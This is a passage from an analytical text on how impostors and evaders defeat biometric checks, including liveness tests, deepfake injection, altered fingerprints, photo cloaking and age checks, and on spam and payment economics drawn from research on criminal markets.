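| Unnamed (active) | 0% | about 6% |

If 100 out of 10,000 applicants used fakes like those in the test, Idemia's system would miss about 3 of them and refuse about 475 genuine applicants. The unnamed system would miss none and refuse about 594. Switching from Idemia's system to the unnamed one would therefore refuse about 36 more genuine applicants for each extra impostor stopped. That may be worthwhile if most of the genuine applicants who are refused get through on a second try.

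### What NIST and FIDO require

For remote account opening, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require an IAPAR below 7%, measured according to the 2023 edition of the ISO standard. They also require independent laboratories to test the matching and attack-detection software periodically. For logins, NIST only recommends the 7% limit. It requires a liveness test for faces, recommends one for fingerprints and irises, and bans voice comparison. An earlier draft suggested a limit of 15%, and FaceTec, a vendor of liveness tests, urged NIST to set it at zero.

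Even if a fake can succeed in at most 7% of attempts, an impostor who tries repeatedly can have a much higher chance of getting in. NIST lets a login system accept 5 failed attempts in a row before it imposes a delay, or 10 if the system has a liveness test that meets the guidelines. If a fake succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, an impostor has a 30% chance of getting in within 5 attempts and a 52% chance within 10. A stranger who uses their own finger, at the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 0.1% chance within 10. Repeated attempts with the same mask are unlikely to be independent, since the system will probably detect the same flaw each time. An impostor who improves the mask between attempts may have a better chance.

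NIST also allows biometric logins only in combination with a physical device, such as the owner's phone. An impostor therefore needs the device as well as a copy of the trait, which makes the attack hard to repeat against thousands of people. Someone opening an account in another person's name doesn't need that person's device.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, runs its own certification. Laboratories that follow its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) use the document's lists of attack types for fingerprints and faces, and need approval for the types they choose for traits it doesn't cover. A 2017 revision raised the number of test subjects for attack detection from 4 to 10, which is still a small sample. If 1 person in 20 has a face that is unusually easy to fake, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 subjects does.

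Version 5.0 of the certification brings the rules for face verification closer to NIST's. It requires more subjects in some tests and lowers the maximum allowed rates of false acceptance and false rejection, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026).

### When the impostor chooses the fake

Suppose a laboratory tries ten types of fake 100 times each. Nine types never succeed and the tenth succeeds 40 times. The average success rate is 4%, but an impostor who knows about the tenth type will use it and succeed 40% of the time. Under the ISO standard, laboratories therefore report error rates separately for each type. But if the laboratory had left out the tenth type, the system would still have had a perfect score.

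A laboratory learns little about types of fake it hasn't tried by running more tests on the types it has. If 150 attempts with one type all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true success rate for fakes of that type, made in the same way, is below 2%.

An impostor's choice of attack also depends on costs. Suppose a printed photo costs $5 and succeeds 1% of the time, while a custom mask costs $500 and succeeds 20% of the time. If access is worth $1,000, the photo earns an average of $5 per attempt and the mask loses $300. If access is worth $10,000, the photo earns $95 and the mask earns $1,500. The same system would therefore attract different attacks at a shop and at a private bank, and its designer cannot predict them from a single pass rate.

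The Homeland Security tests group attacks partly by expense. Facephi, a vendor that took part, describes class A as printed photos and images on a screen, class B as paper masks and video playback, and class C as attacks that need specialised hardware and substantial investment. A system's ranking may depend on the class. Aware, which entered one active and one passive liveness system, reported that the active one stopped every attack in classes A and B and the passive one stopped every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*.

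Laboratories can also keep some attack types secret. According to a summary by the vendor ID R&D, NIST did this in the evaluation of passive liveness software reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* by Ngan, Grother and Hom. Vendors could not tune their software to the undisclosed types, so the results for these better indicate how it would handle an unfamiliar fake. However, they cover only fakes that the testers thought of, and the evaluation left out injected images.

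### False video behind the camera

A liveness test can look for signs of a physical fake, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen. Injected video may have none of these signs, because nobody has to hold anything up to the camera. For this reason, a respondent to a consultation by NIST (2020) proposed a separate term for such attacks. NIST now says that liveness tests give some protection, since the false video still has to look live, but can't stop every attack.

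Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a testing laboratory, told a conference in October 2026 that false data can enter through the camera feed, the app or device, or the connection between the app and the remote system that makes the decision. He grouped the methods into six kinds and said that one of them, emulating a mobile device in software, mostly fails against current detectors. Biometric Update also reports that he said vendors disagree about which parts of this chain they are responsible for. A system could therefore contain only certified products and still have a gap between them.

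An injection test has to vary both the false image and the way it enters the system, because attackers can inject images in several ways. Europe has a separate technical specification for these tests, CEN/TS 18099, with several levels, according to the vendor iProov (2025). The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) covers injection only in its certification for face verification. Kantara, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

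NIST requires services to look for signs that a video doesn't come from a real camera and to check everything an applicant submits for forgery, but it sets no maximum success rate for injection attacks. Services must test their automated image analysis on available forgeries. On request, they must tell the organisations that rely on them which kinds of forgery they tested and how many the analysis missed. An organisation comparing two services may therefore get figures based on different sets of forgeries.

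Those sets can also be too easy. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, tried face-swapping apps and showed the conference results from two of them. One app's video matched the intended victim in every frame, and the other's matched in none. She found that most of the fakes in the standard datasets for training detectors don't match the person they are meant to imitate. A matcher would reject these anyway, so detecting them is weak evidence that a detector would catch the fakes that could get in.

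Injection is also easier to repeat than a mask attack, because a mask imitates one person, while face-swapping software can be reused on the next victim with a new photo. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device where possible, because a central system could let attackers work on a larger scale. One defense against injection is to display random shapes on the applicant's screen and check that their reflections appear in the applicant's eyes in the right order. A face-swapping program would then have to produce the correct reflections in real time. Schuckers said that this seems to work.

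### Thirty borrowed faces in Murcia

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of impersonating people in video calls with a company that issues digital certificates. These certificates let their holders sign documents online. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people, and wanted the signatures for later frauds. He held a forged identity card up to the camera while software changed his face to match its photo, combining a presentation attack on the document with false video of the face. He also used lighting to imitate the card's security features.

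The deepfake software lagged for about a second during one call, and the company's staff saw the man's real face. The company had reported a series of suspicious requests, which started the investigation, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). Police have not said how many attempts succeeded. The man is charged with forging official documents.

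Each attempt adds to the risk of exposure, which a laboratory error rate doesn't include. If each call had a 2% chance of revealing the caller's face, the chance of exposure within 38 calls would be 54%. The suspect also needed a large supply of apparently unrelated identities. Police found more than 320 phone lines, most registered under stolen names, but only 24 mobile devices, or about 13 lines per device. NIST recommends checks that recognise a returning device as a defence against repeated attacks. If the service can detect the device, these checks might link applications that use different phone numbers.

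Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) argues that injection detection could have stopped him. It also reports that deepfake incidents in Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. Such counts may rise because criminals make more attempts or because detectors catch more of them, and they don't show how many attempts succeed or how much money they bring in. Growth figures from companies that sell detectors have the same problem, and those companies have a commercial interest in reporting growth.

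### Altered documents and lookalikes

In another Spanish case, the victim answered an advertisement for a rental flat and sent the supposed landlord a copy of an identity card. According to El Faro de Melilla, the fraudsters changed the photo, signature and address, opened bank accounts with the altered card, and took out two loans worth more than €60,000 in total.

If a bank compares a selfie with a document whose photo has been replaced with the impostor's, the impostor can use their own face. The matcher and the liveness test correctly find that the face matches and the person is alive, but neither detects that the document was altered. Only the document check, or a comparison with official records, can stop the fraud. In the Homeland Security programme, only one of seven document checks met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document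 validation disastrously ineffective*. NIST allows an automated document check to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

Whether 10% is low enough depends on the payoff. In another police case, buyers in Spain paid forgers €1,000 to €3,000 per document, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Detenidas 64 personas que adquirían documentos falsos en el extranjero*. If a €3,000 document gave a fraudster a 10% chance of obtaining €60,000, the average profit would be €3,000 per document. The document check would have to stop more than 95% of forgeries to make the fraud unprofitable. This calculation combines two unrelated cases and leaves out credit checks, other costs and the risk of prison, all of which reduce the profit. Using the same document at several banks would increase it.

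An impostor who looks like the owner of a stolen identity document may not need to fake anything. *Seven arrested over stolen ID bank fraud* (Barna News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 police arrested seven people accused of using stolen identity documents and lookalikes to withdraw €48,239 from bank accounts. Neither a liveness test nor a forgery check would help against such a fraud, because the person is alive and the document can be genuine.

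A gang can also get more false matches by choosing its victims. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to a random pair of people. Seven people with 1,000 stolen documents can form 7,000 pairs, which at that rate would contain an average of 0.7 false matches. They would probably find more by picking victims close to their own age and appearance. NIST requires training for staff who compare faces with documents, and says the training should cover relatives, twins and people who look alike.

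An impostor can also trick the real person into passing the check. NIST's list of threats includes persuading someone to complete an identity check under false pretences, for example by posing as an employer. The face, document and video are all genuine, so the service can detect the fraud only from other evidence, such as a device already used to open accounts for several people.

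## People who try not to be recognised

An impostor has to resemble one particular person, but someone hiding from a watch-list succeeds if the system gives almost any wrong answer. Besides wanted criminals, evaders include people who register twice under different names, people who don't want strangers to identify their photos, and children who want to pass for 16.

### A larger target

People can change their faces less if they only need to be mistaken for someone else, rather than for a chosen person, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). Evaders also benefit from a matcher's ordinary errors. Biggio and colleagues' face-and-fingerprint system stopped almost every impostor who didn't use a fake face or fingerprint, but it failed to match 1 in 10 genuine users. If police used it to look for wanted people, it would miss about 1 in 10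 of them even if they wore no disguise.

An evader usually has to succeed every time, whereas an impostor with five attempts at a login needs to succeed only once. Someone who gets past each camera 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing 20 cameras unrecognised, if the cameras' errors are independent. Being mistaken for somebody else on the watch-list doesn't help the evader.

Ngan and colleagues treat impersonation as a form of evasion, because anyone trying to look like someone else is also trying not to look like themselves. But Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that an impostor can succeed at the first and fail at the second, because one altered image can score above the matcher's threshold for two people. In their experiments, most of the altered images that passed for the victim on an unfamiliar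 recogniser still matched the attacker. An impostor who also wants to avoid prosecution therefore has to match the victim's face without matching their own.

People who only want privacy have a reason to avoid impersonation. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) warns that if a privacy tool makes its user look like another real person and the user then commits a crime, the police may suspect the person being impersonated.

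### Fingerprints altered by their owners

Police and border agencies search stored fingerprints for wanted people and for people who have already registered under another name. Some people damage their own fingers to defeat these searches. *Altered Fingerprints* (Yoon, Feng and Jain, 2012) cites reports that hundreds of asylum seekers had cut, abraded or burned their fingertips to avoid identification by Eurodac, the European Union's asylum fingerprint system.

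Yoon and colleagues obtained 4,433 altered fingerprints, belonging to 270 people, from a law enforcement agency. For 1,335 of them, the agency also had a print of the same finger from before the alteration. They ran these pairs through a commercial matcher, using a threshold at which it made no false matches on a standard set of 2,000 fingers. The matcher failed to link 83% of the pairs.

The 17% that it did link matter because police usually take prints from all ten fingers. If each altered finger had an independent 17% chance of matching, a person who had altered all ten would have at least one match 84% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because someone who badly damages one finger probably does the same to the others, so the chances are not independent, and because a search through millions of records might need a stricter threshold. But 43% of the ten-finger records included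 at least one unaltered finger, which would make a match more likely.

These figures cover only people whose alterations the authorities eventually noticed, so they probably understate how well alteration works. Yoon and colleagues say that almost all known cases were discovered by means other than the matching software. In 2009, for example, a woman got past Japan's immigration system after surgery that swapped the prints of her left and right hands. Police arrested her over a false marriage licence and became suspicious when they saw her scars. A matcher that ignores finger positions might have identified her, but comparing each finger with all ten on file takes 100 comparisons per person instead of 10.

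Software can also look for the alteration itself. Alterations may destroy the ridge pattern, rearrange it, or replace it with another that looks natural. Standard quality-control software flags many destroyed patterns, but it gave about 7% of all the altered prints its highest grade. Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *Altered Fingerprints*, trained a neural network that detected 99.24% of altered prints while wrongly flagging 2% of normal ones. An earlier detector by Yoon and colleagues detected 70.2% at about the same false-alarm rate. Tabassi and colleagues used different images for training and testing but don't say whether the images came from different people. One person supplied 137 of the altered prints, so the network may do worse on people who weren't in its training data.

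Half of the prints in that test were altered, whereas very few travellers have altered fingers. Suppose 1 traveller in 10,000 has them, and the detector's error rates are the same for travellers as for single prints. Among a million travellers, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 evaders and about 20,000 other people. Many of those 20,000 could be manual workers or older people with worn skin, or patients whose illness or cancer drugs have erased their prints. Yoon and colleagues want a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower, with a second inspection for anyone the software flags. Even at 1%, about 100 people would need that inspection for every evader found.

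In 2014, FBI examiners found 412 records of fingerprints that showed signs of deliberate alteration, according to *Altered Fingerprints*, a 2015 article in the bureau's Law Enforcement Bulletin. Nearly all the people in these records had long criminal histories, and many had altered their fingers to re-enter the United States after deportation. People who accept permanent injury to avoid deportation must value avoiding it highly, even if a designer can't put a price on it. According to the article, they falsely believed the alteration would hide who they were, and a better matcher won't deter people who don't know about it.

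### How NIST scores evasion

Ngan and colleagues evaluated passive liveness software, scoring the detection of impersonation and of evasion as separate tasks. All 82 programs attempted to detect impersonation, and 27 also attempted to detect evasion. For attack types with the same number of images in both tasks, the table shows the lowest miss rate any program achieved while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine images.

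| Attack type | Missed as impersonation | Missed as evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type | 13% | 62% |

The best of 82 programs will tend to beat the best of 27, which may explain part of the gap but can't explain all of it, because programs that attempted both tasks also had different error rates on the same attacks. The gap also depends on the threshold. If an operator tolerates missing only 1% of attacks of the undisclosed type, the best program at detecting impersonation wrongly flags 20.0% of genuine images, and the best at detecting evasion flags 19.1%.

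Someone whose silicone mask the software misses is still caught if the matcher recognises them, so a miss in this test doesn't mean that somebody evaded recognition.

Ngan and colleagues also included ordinary protective face masks, but only in the evasion task. Two programs detected the masks in all 1,209 images at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting a mask doesn't show why someone is wearing it, so a hospital that treated every masked visitor as an evader would be wrong about nearly all of them.

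### Photos that must fool every later recogniser

Companies collect photos from the web and use them to identify people elsewhere. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool that lets people who want privacy poison this data by making small changes to their photos before posting them. A recogniser trained on someone's "cloaked" photos learns the wrong features for that person, and should then fail to recognise them in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera. In the original tests, the tool succeeded every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

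*LowKey* (2021), which presented a rival tool, objected that those tests used a gallery of only 50 images. It also recommended checking whether the right person appears among the top 50 candidates, because a recogniser can be useful even if its first match is wrong.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, make a more basic objection, which concerns the order in which the two sides act:

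1. The evader cloaks a photo with the best tool available that day and posts it.
2. A company copies the photo, and the evader can no longer change the company's copy.
3. The company later obtains a recogniser that resists the cloak. It can train one on examples from the public cloaking tool, or simply wait for recognition technology to improve.
4. It applies the new recogniser to the old photo. If the evader's newer photos carry a stronger cloak, it ignores them.
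5. Faces change slowly, so the old photo may still identify the evader ten years later.

The cloak therefore has to work against every recogniser that appears while the photo still resembles the person in it. If there were a 20% chance each year that a new recogniser would defeat today's cloaks, a cloak would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. Better cloaks can't protect photos that companies have already copied, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect no arms race.

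Like someone who cloaks a photo, the filter operator in a Stackelberg game commits first, but the operator can replace the filter when spammers adapt. People who change their appearance in front of a camera move second. The camera's operator has already chosen a recogniser, and the evader can adapt to it, so the objection to cloaked photos doesn't extend to disguises.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, they cloaked all of one person's training photos and had the recogniser try to identify that person in uncloaked ones. Against a standard recogniser, cloaking raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%, depending on the tool. After they retrained the recogniser on photos cloaked with the tools, it made no more errors on cloaked users than on anyone else.

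Operators of face recognisers could also defeat cloaking by waiting for newer models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially misled only the recogniser it had targeted. An updated version from April 2021 misled several more but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey did better, fooling MagFace too, but failed against a recogniser based on CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. People who had started with the old Fawkes couldn't protect themselves by updating. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, a recogniser that the new cloak alone fooled every time made errors in only 6% of cases.

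A single uncloaked photo was enough to break the protection, and many people already have uncloaked photos online. Cloaking can also leave its users worse off. They may post photos they would otherwise have kept private, and software can pick out cloaked photos with 99.8% precision, so the police could single out people who use such tools. The test may have made recognition easier than it is in practice, because all the photos were well aligned and only one person at a time used a cloak. However, it also favoured the evader by counting any wrong first guess as a successful evasion.

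### Cloaks tested in 2025 and 2026

Later results mostly support the timing argument. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the commercial services of Amazon and Face++ to compare photos before and after cloaking. For Fawkes and two other tools, most similarity scores were still above the services' thresholds for a match. Wang and colleagues attribute this to updates to the services since the tools first appeared, but their procedure differed from the original ones, which may explain some of the tools' decline in effectiveness.

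Wang and colleagues propose replacing the face with one that a machine would identify as someone else but friends would still find familiar. They argue that later recognisers can't undo this, because the original identity is no longer there to extract. However, friends would recognise the person partly from hair, clothing and setting, and software might learn to use the same clues. Wang and colleagues leave this kind of identification out of their threat model because they consider it inaccurate.

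Developers continue to report high protection rates. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports tests of one version of a new cloak against six models. The average success rate was about 87% when only the recogniser's first guess counted, and 81% to 83% when its top five guesses counted.

The reliability of such percentages depends on how the test prepares the photos. Deployed systems find the face, rotate and scale it to a standard position, and crop it. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined 13 published methods and found none after 2021 that was known to have been tested this way. Most tests shrank the whole photo or cropped a box around the face. When Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same cloaked photos with proper alignment, the success rate of a standard cloak fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, while that of a stronger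 cloak they had designed fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

They also found that researchers had been copying the same four match thresholds from paper to paper since 2021. For one recogniser, the copied threshold was 0.302, but whole photos required 0.402 to keep false matches at 1%. At the copied threshold, a cloaked photo with a similarity of 0.35 to its owner would still match the owner, and one with a similarity of 0.35 to the person it is meant to imitate would count as a successful impersonation. Neither would match at the correct threshold. Using the copied threshold therefore understates evasion and overstates impersonation. Correcting it more than halved the impersonation success of two published methods, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

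Alignment had weakened the cloaks, but designing them for aligned faces raised the standard cloak's success rate from 24.4% to 74.6% and the stronger one's to 98.2%. Cloaks can therefore work well against current recognisers. The timing argument still holds, because a company can store the photos and wait for a better recogniser.

### Children who want to pass for older

A child can pass an age check with any face, document or birth date that appears to be over the limit, without looking like a particular adult or hiding who they are. Some borrowers in strategic classification can meet a lender's requirement through effort, but a 15-year-old can't make themselves older, so any change that gets them past the check misrepresents their age.

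Britain has required strong age checks for pornography and certain other harmful content since July 2025. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Three months later, more than 85% of under-16s in a University of Newcastle study of 408 Australian adolescents were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts (Thubron, *Australia's teen social media ban stumbles as platforms skip age checks*). The analysis found little evidence that the restrictions were working (Carey, 2026, *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia’s social media ban for under-16s*).

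Many of these children never had to fool a classifier. The Molly Rose Foundation found that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who already had accounts on restricted platforms could still use at least one, most of them without a workaround. KJR, the testing firm that ran the government's trial of age-checking software, opened 50 accounts on nine platforms and gave the user's age as 16. None of the nine asked for proof of age, according to The Indian Express' *Australia’s teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle*. The tenth platform, Kick, required it from everyone.

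KJR's result is weaker evidence of evasion than it may seem, because 16-year-olds are allowed to have accounts. Meta replied that platforms should ask for proof of age when an account's behaviour suggests a child, and that the test accounts may not have behaved like one. But some of the accounts received ads for youth banking, which KJR took as a sign that the platform had registered the user's age range. More accurate face scans would make no difference to children who are never asked for a scan.

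In England and Wales, 32% of teenagers surveyed said they had got round an age check, according to Biometric Update's *New data on age check circumvention helps build case for platform accountability*. The most common methods were using a virtual private network to hide their location (12%) and visiting sites without checks (9%), neither of which involves fooling an age classifier. Biometric Update notes that the survey doesn't count the teenagers who gave up because of a check, which is the figure needed to judge whether checks work.

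Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and found that about 32% of the children had bypassed an age check. The most common method was entering a false birth date, and fooling a face scan was less common, according to Sims in *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts*. About a sixth of parents had helped. In those families, a designer would be wrong to assume that the adult who owns the account supports the check.

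Sims also describes a 12-year-old whose estimated age rose to 15 with a painted moustache, and cites research suggesting that face scans are less accurate for teenagers than for adults. A vendor's average error over all ages is therefore a poor guide to its error near a limit of 16. Suppose estimates for teenagers are correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years. With a threshold of 16, the scan would accept 31% of children who have just turned 15 and refuse 31% of people who have just turned 17. Raising the threshold to 18 would reduce the share of 15-year-olds accepted to 7%, but increase the share of 17-year-olds refused to 69%. At the original threshold, a 15-year-old with no disguise and three attempts would have a 67% chance of passing if the errors were independent.

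Platforms can follow up a doubtful scan with another check, but Australian law doesn't let them rely solely on government-issued identification.

### Whether an evader is an adversary

An operator who wants to know how often a system fails has good reason to model evaders as strategic adversaries, because testing only on people who cooperate would hide the errors that evaders cause. A matcher makes the same error whether the person who altered their fingerprints is a murderer or a frightened asylum seeker. Some evaders are people the public has strong reasons to find, and the methods that hide them from a watch-list may be the same ones that protect a protester's privacy. If a designer exempted sympathetic evaders from testing, other evaders could exploit the same weaknesses.

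The case against treating these people as adversaries is that designers may then assume they have a right to identify them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the convention in poisoning research and call the person cloaking their photos the "attacker" and the company the "defender", but they point out that the company is the one trying to breach the person's privacy. A company that collects faces without permission may have no right to defeat the cloaks, even if it can. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want legislation to restrict such systems because they don't think technology can protect people from them. Treating evasion as hostile can also make any apparent attempt at it grounds for suspicion, which harms people with worn fingertips or protective masks who aren't evading anything.

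Designers can model evaders' behaviour without assuming that stopping them is always a benefit. Let p be the probability that a person is evading, and r the share of evaders whom the operator has a legitimate reason to stop. If stopping anyone else counts as a false alarm, the operator should stop a person only when

p × r > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the right-hand side is 0.1. If the operator has good reason to stop every evader, it should act when the probability of evasion is above 10%. If it has good reason to stop only one evader in five, the probability has to be above 50%. If it has good reason to stop fewer than one in ten, it shouldn't stop people for evasion, even when it is certain they are evading.

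The value of r depends on law and purpose, and can't be learned from training data. It might be high at a border that searches for people with deportation orders, and close to zero for a company that compiles a face database without consent. A second check that takes little effort lowers C_fa, which justifies acting on weaker evidence, but only if an honest person can pass it. Someone who has lost their fingerprints to illness will fail every fingerprint check and needs a different kind.

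Evaders also differ in how easily they give up. Someone trying to avoid deportation may never give up, while a teenager may stop after a minor inconvenience or switch to a site without checks. Age checks are meant to protect the children who evade them, so punishing those children would add to the harm. Australia's fines apply to the platforms, and the government has proposed doubling the maximum to AU$99 million.

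## Prices and profits measured in criminal markets

Whether an attack breaks even depends on prices and success rates that criminals don't publish. Researchers have obtained some of these figures by infiltrating a criminal network, placing orders with illegal shops, and collecting the prices that criminal suppliers advertise to customers.

### Twenty-eight orders from 350 million emails

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took over part of an existing spam campaign to find out how often spam leads to a sale. The spammers used Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control without their owners' knowledge). Storm's master servers passed email templates and address lists through intermediate computers to the "workers" that sent the spam.

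The researchers ran eight of these intermediate computers. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign passed through, their software replaced the links to the spammers' shop with links to a close copy the researchers had built. The workers still sent the same number of emails to the same people, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless site. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but saw an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a purchase. They excluded visits by security companies' software, which made most of the requests to the site.

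The experiment covered 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the sending lists, including repeats | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Deliveries to mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The spam campaign produced one purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. The steepest drop was from emails delivered to mail servers to visits to the shop, with one visit for every 7,900 deliveries. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this drop was due to spam filters and how much to people ignoring the emails.

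In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo about 1 in 58,000, and Hotmail none. But many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filtering, and most of the visitors probably came from these.

### The most a spammer could pay

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Dividing by the number of emails gives the revenue per million:

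$2,731.88 ÷ 347.59 = $7.86

A spammer who kept all of this revenue would break even if sending a million emails cost $7.86. Most spammers worked on commission for an online shop. If the commission was half the sale price, as Kanich and colleagues assume, the break-even cost was $3.93 per million emails.

The market price for sending spam was just under $80 per million messages, according to reports at the time. At $80, the campaign would have cost about $27,800 to send and earned the spammer $1,366. To break even, the spammer would have needed to send it for about a twentieth of that price.

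Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, so they probably weren't paying the market price. The address lists for the pharmacy campaign closely resembled those for the emails that spread Storm itself, which suggests that the same people ran both. If so, their main cost was the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. The experiment covered about 1.5% of Storm's workers, and scaling its revenue up to all of them gives about $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the shop's share, so the business could have been quite profitable.

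Suppose better filters halve the number of emails that reach readers, and purchases halve too. The break-even price falls from $3.93 to $1.96 per million. A spammer with costs of $3 per million goes from a profit of $0.93 to a loss of $1.04. One with costs of $1 still makes money, but profit per million falls by two-thirds, from $2.93 to $0.96. A filter can therefore put some spammers out of business even if it lets through half the spam it used to.

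Making a spam campaign unprofitable requires better filtering across most of the addresses that spammers target. Gmail had about 3% of them in 2008. If its users were as likely to buy as anyone else, blocking every spam to Gmail would have cut the spammers' revenue by only 3%. A mail provider can protect its own users this way, but can't make the campaign unprofitable unless other providers improve their filters too.

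Low revenue also limits what a spammer can spend on disguising each email. Each email delivered to a mail server brought in about three-thousandths of a cent, too little to pay someone to edit emails individually. Storm's templates varied the wording automatically, which cost almost nothing per email.

All these estimates rest on 28 orders. Chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40, which would put the break-even price before commission anywhere from about $5 to $11. Some of the customers might also have failed to pay. Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and their own rates varied between campaigns. In another Storm campaign, which offered an electronic postcard, about 1 email in 265,000 led somebody to run a program that would normally have infected their computer, 47 times the purchase rate in the pharmacy campaign.

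### Why banks were harder to replace than websites

A shop that advertises through spam needs a domain name, a web host, a supplier of goods and a bank that accepts card payments, as well as a way to send email. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this whole chain in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and identified the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders and worked out which banks received the money.

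Payment records for 76 of the orders led to just 13 banks. Three of these handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. (The share of actual sales may differ, since some shops sell more per email than others.)

Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company responsible for almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than $1 and easily switch registrars. Web hosting cost as little as $30 a month. Opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

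Losing any link costs a shop the price of a replacement plus the revenue lost while finding one. Suppose a shop takes in $7,000 a day, roughly what Storm's whole pharmacy campaign would have earned. If replacing a domain costs $1 and takes an hour, the shop loses about $290. If replacing a bank takes ten days, it loses $70,000 in revenue.

The bank may also keep money it already holds. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. At $7,000 a day in revenue, the holdback can reach $126,000. Losing the bank could therefore cost this shop almost 700 times as much as losing the domain.

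### What happened when accounts closed

Companies whose brands these shops were copying began to act on the idea by placing test orders, tracing the shops' banks, and complaining to Visa or MasterCard. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card network then warns the shop's bank, which investigates and can contest the complaint. A bank that doesn't contest it must prevent further such sales or face rising fines.

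McCoy and colleagues measured the effect by placing orders over two years with 40 sales organisations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. Whenever an organisation stopped using a payment account, the researchers checked what happened to their next order from that organisation.

| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
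| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and had little effect on how many sellers stopped taking orders. Changing banks was still expensive, because the old bank often kept more than $1 million.

Within the overall figures, software sellers' accounts failed more often after a complaint, but pharmacies' accounts did not. No further order succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141. These numbers are small, but they fit what the sellers told each other. One large software company had pursued every seller and complained about each new account they opened. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for pirated software.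 Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough. Two software sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints.

Other sellers tried to detect the test orders. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of their identity card, and others refused payment cards from particular banks. McCoy (2016) later described how criminal payment processors combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared blacklists of suspected investigators. The sellers were now running a classifier themselves, and its false positives were real customers. One advertiser said that after his shop began to demand identity documents, only about 10% of his orders went through.

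The threshold formula may explain why sellers tolerate so many false alarms. Suppose a genuine order earns the shop $50, and one test order leads to a loss of $196,000, the bank's total in the earlier example. The shop should then refuse any customer whose chance of being an investigator is above about 1 in 3,900. Test orders can therefore cost a shop far more than the accounts they close, because the shop also turns away genuine customers.

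Pharmacies also began to disguise their sales from the card networks. In 2010 they labelled close to 90% of transactions correctly as medicines. By 2012 they were labelling almost 70% as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics.

Closing merchant accounts works only against criminals who need them. Attempts to replace card payments with Bitcoin and other methods had mostly failed by 2012, because ordinary shoppers wanted to use their cards. A fraudster who persuades a victim to make a bank transfer needs an account to receive the money, but it doesn't have to be a merchant account.

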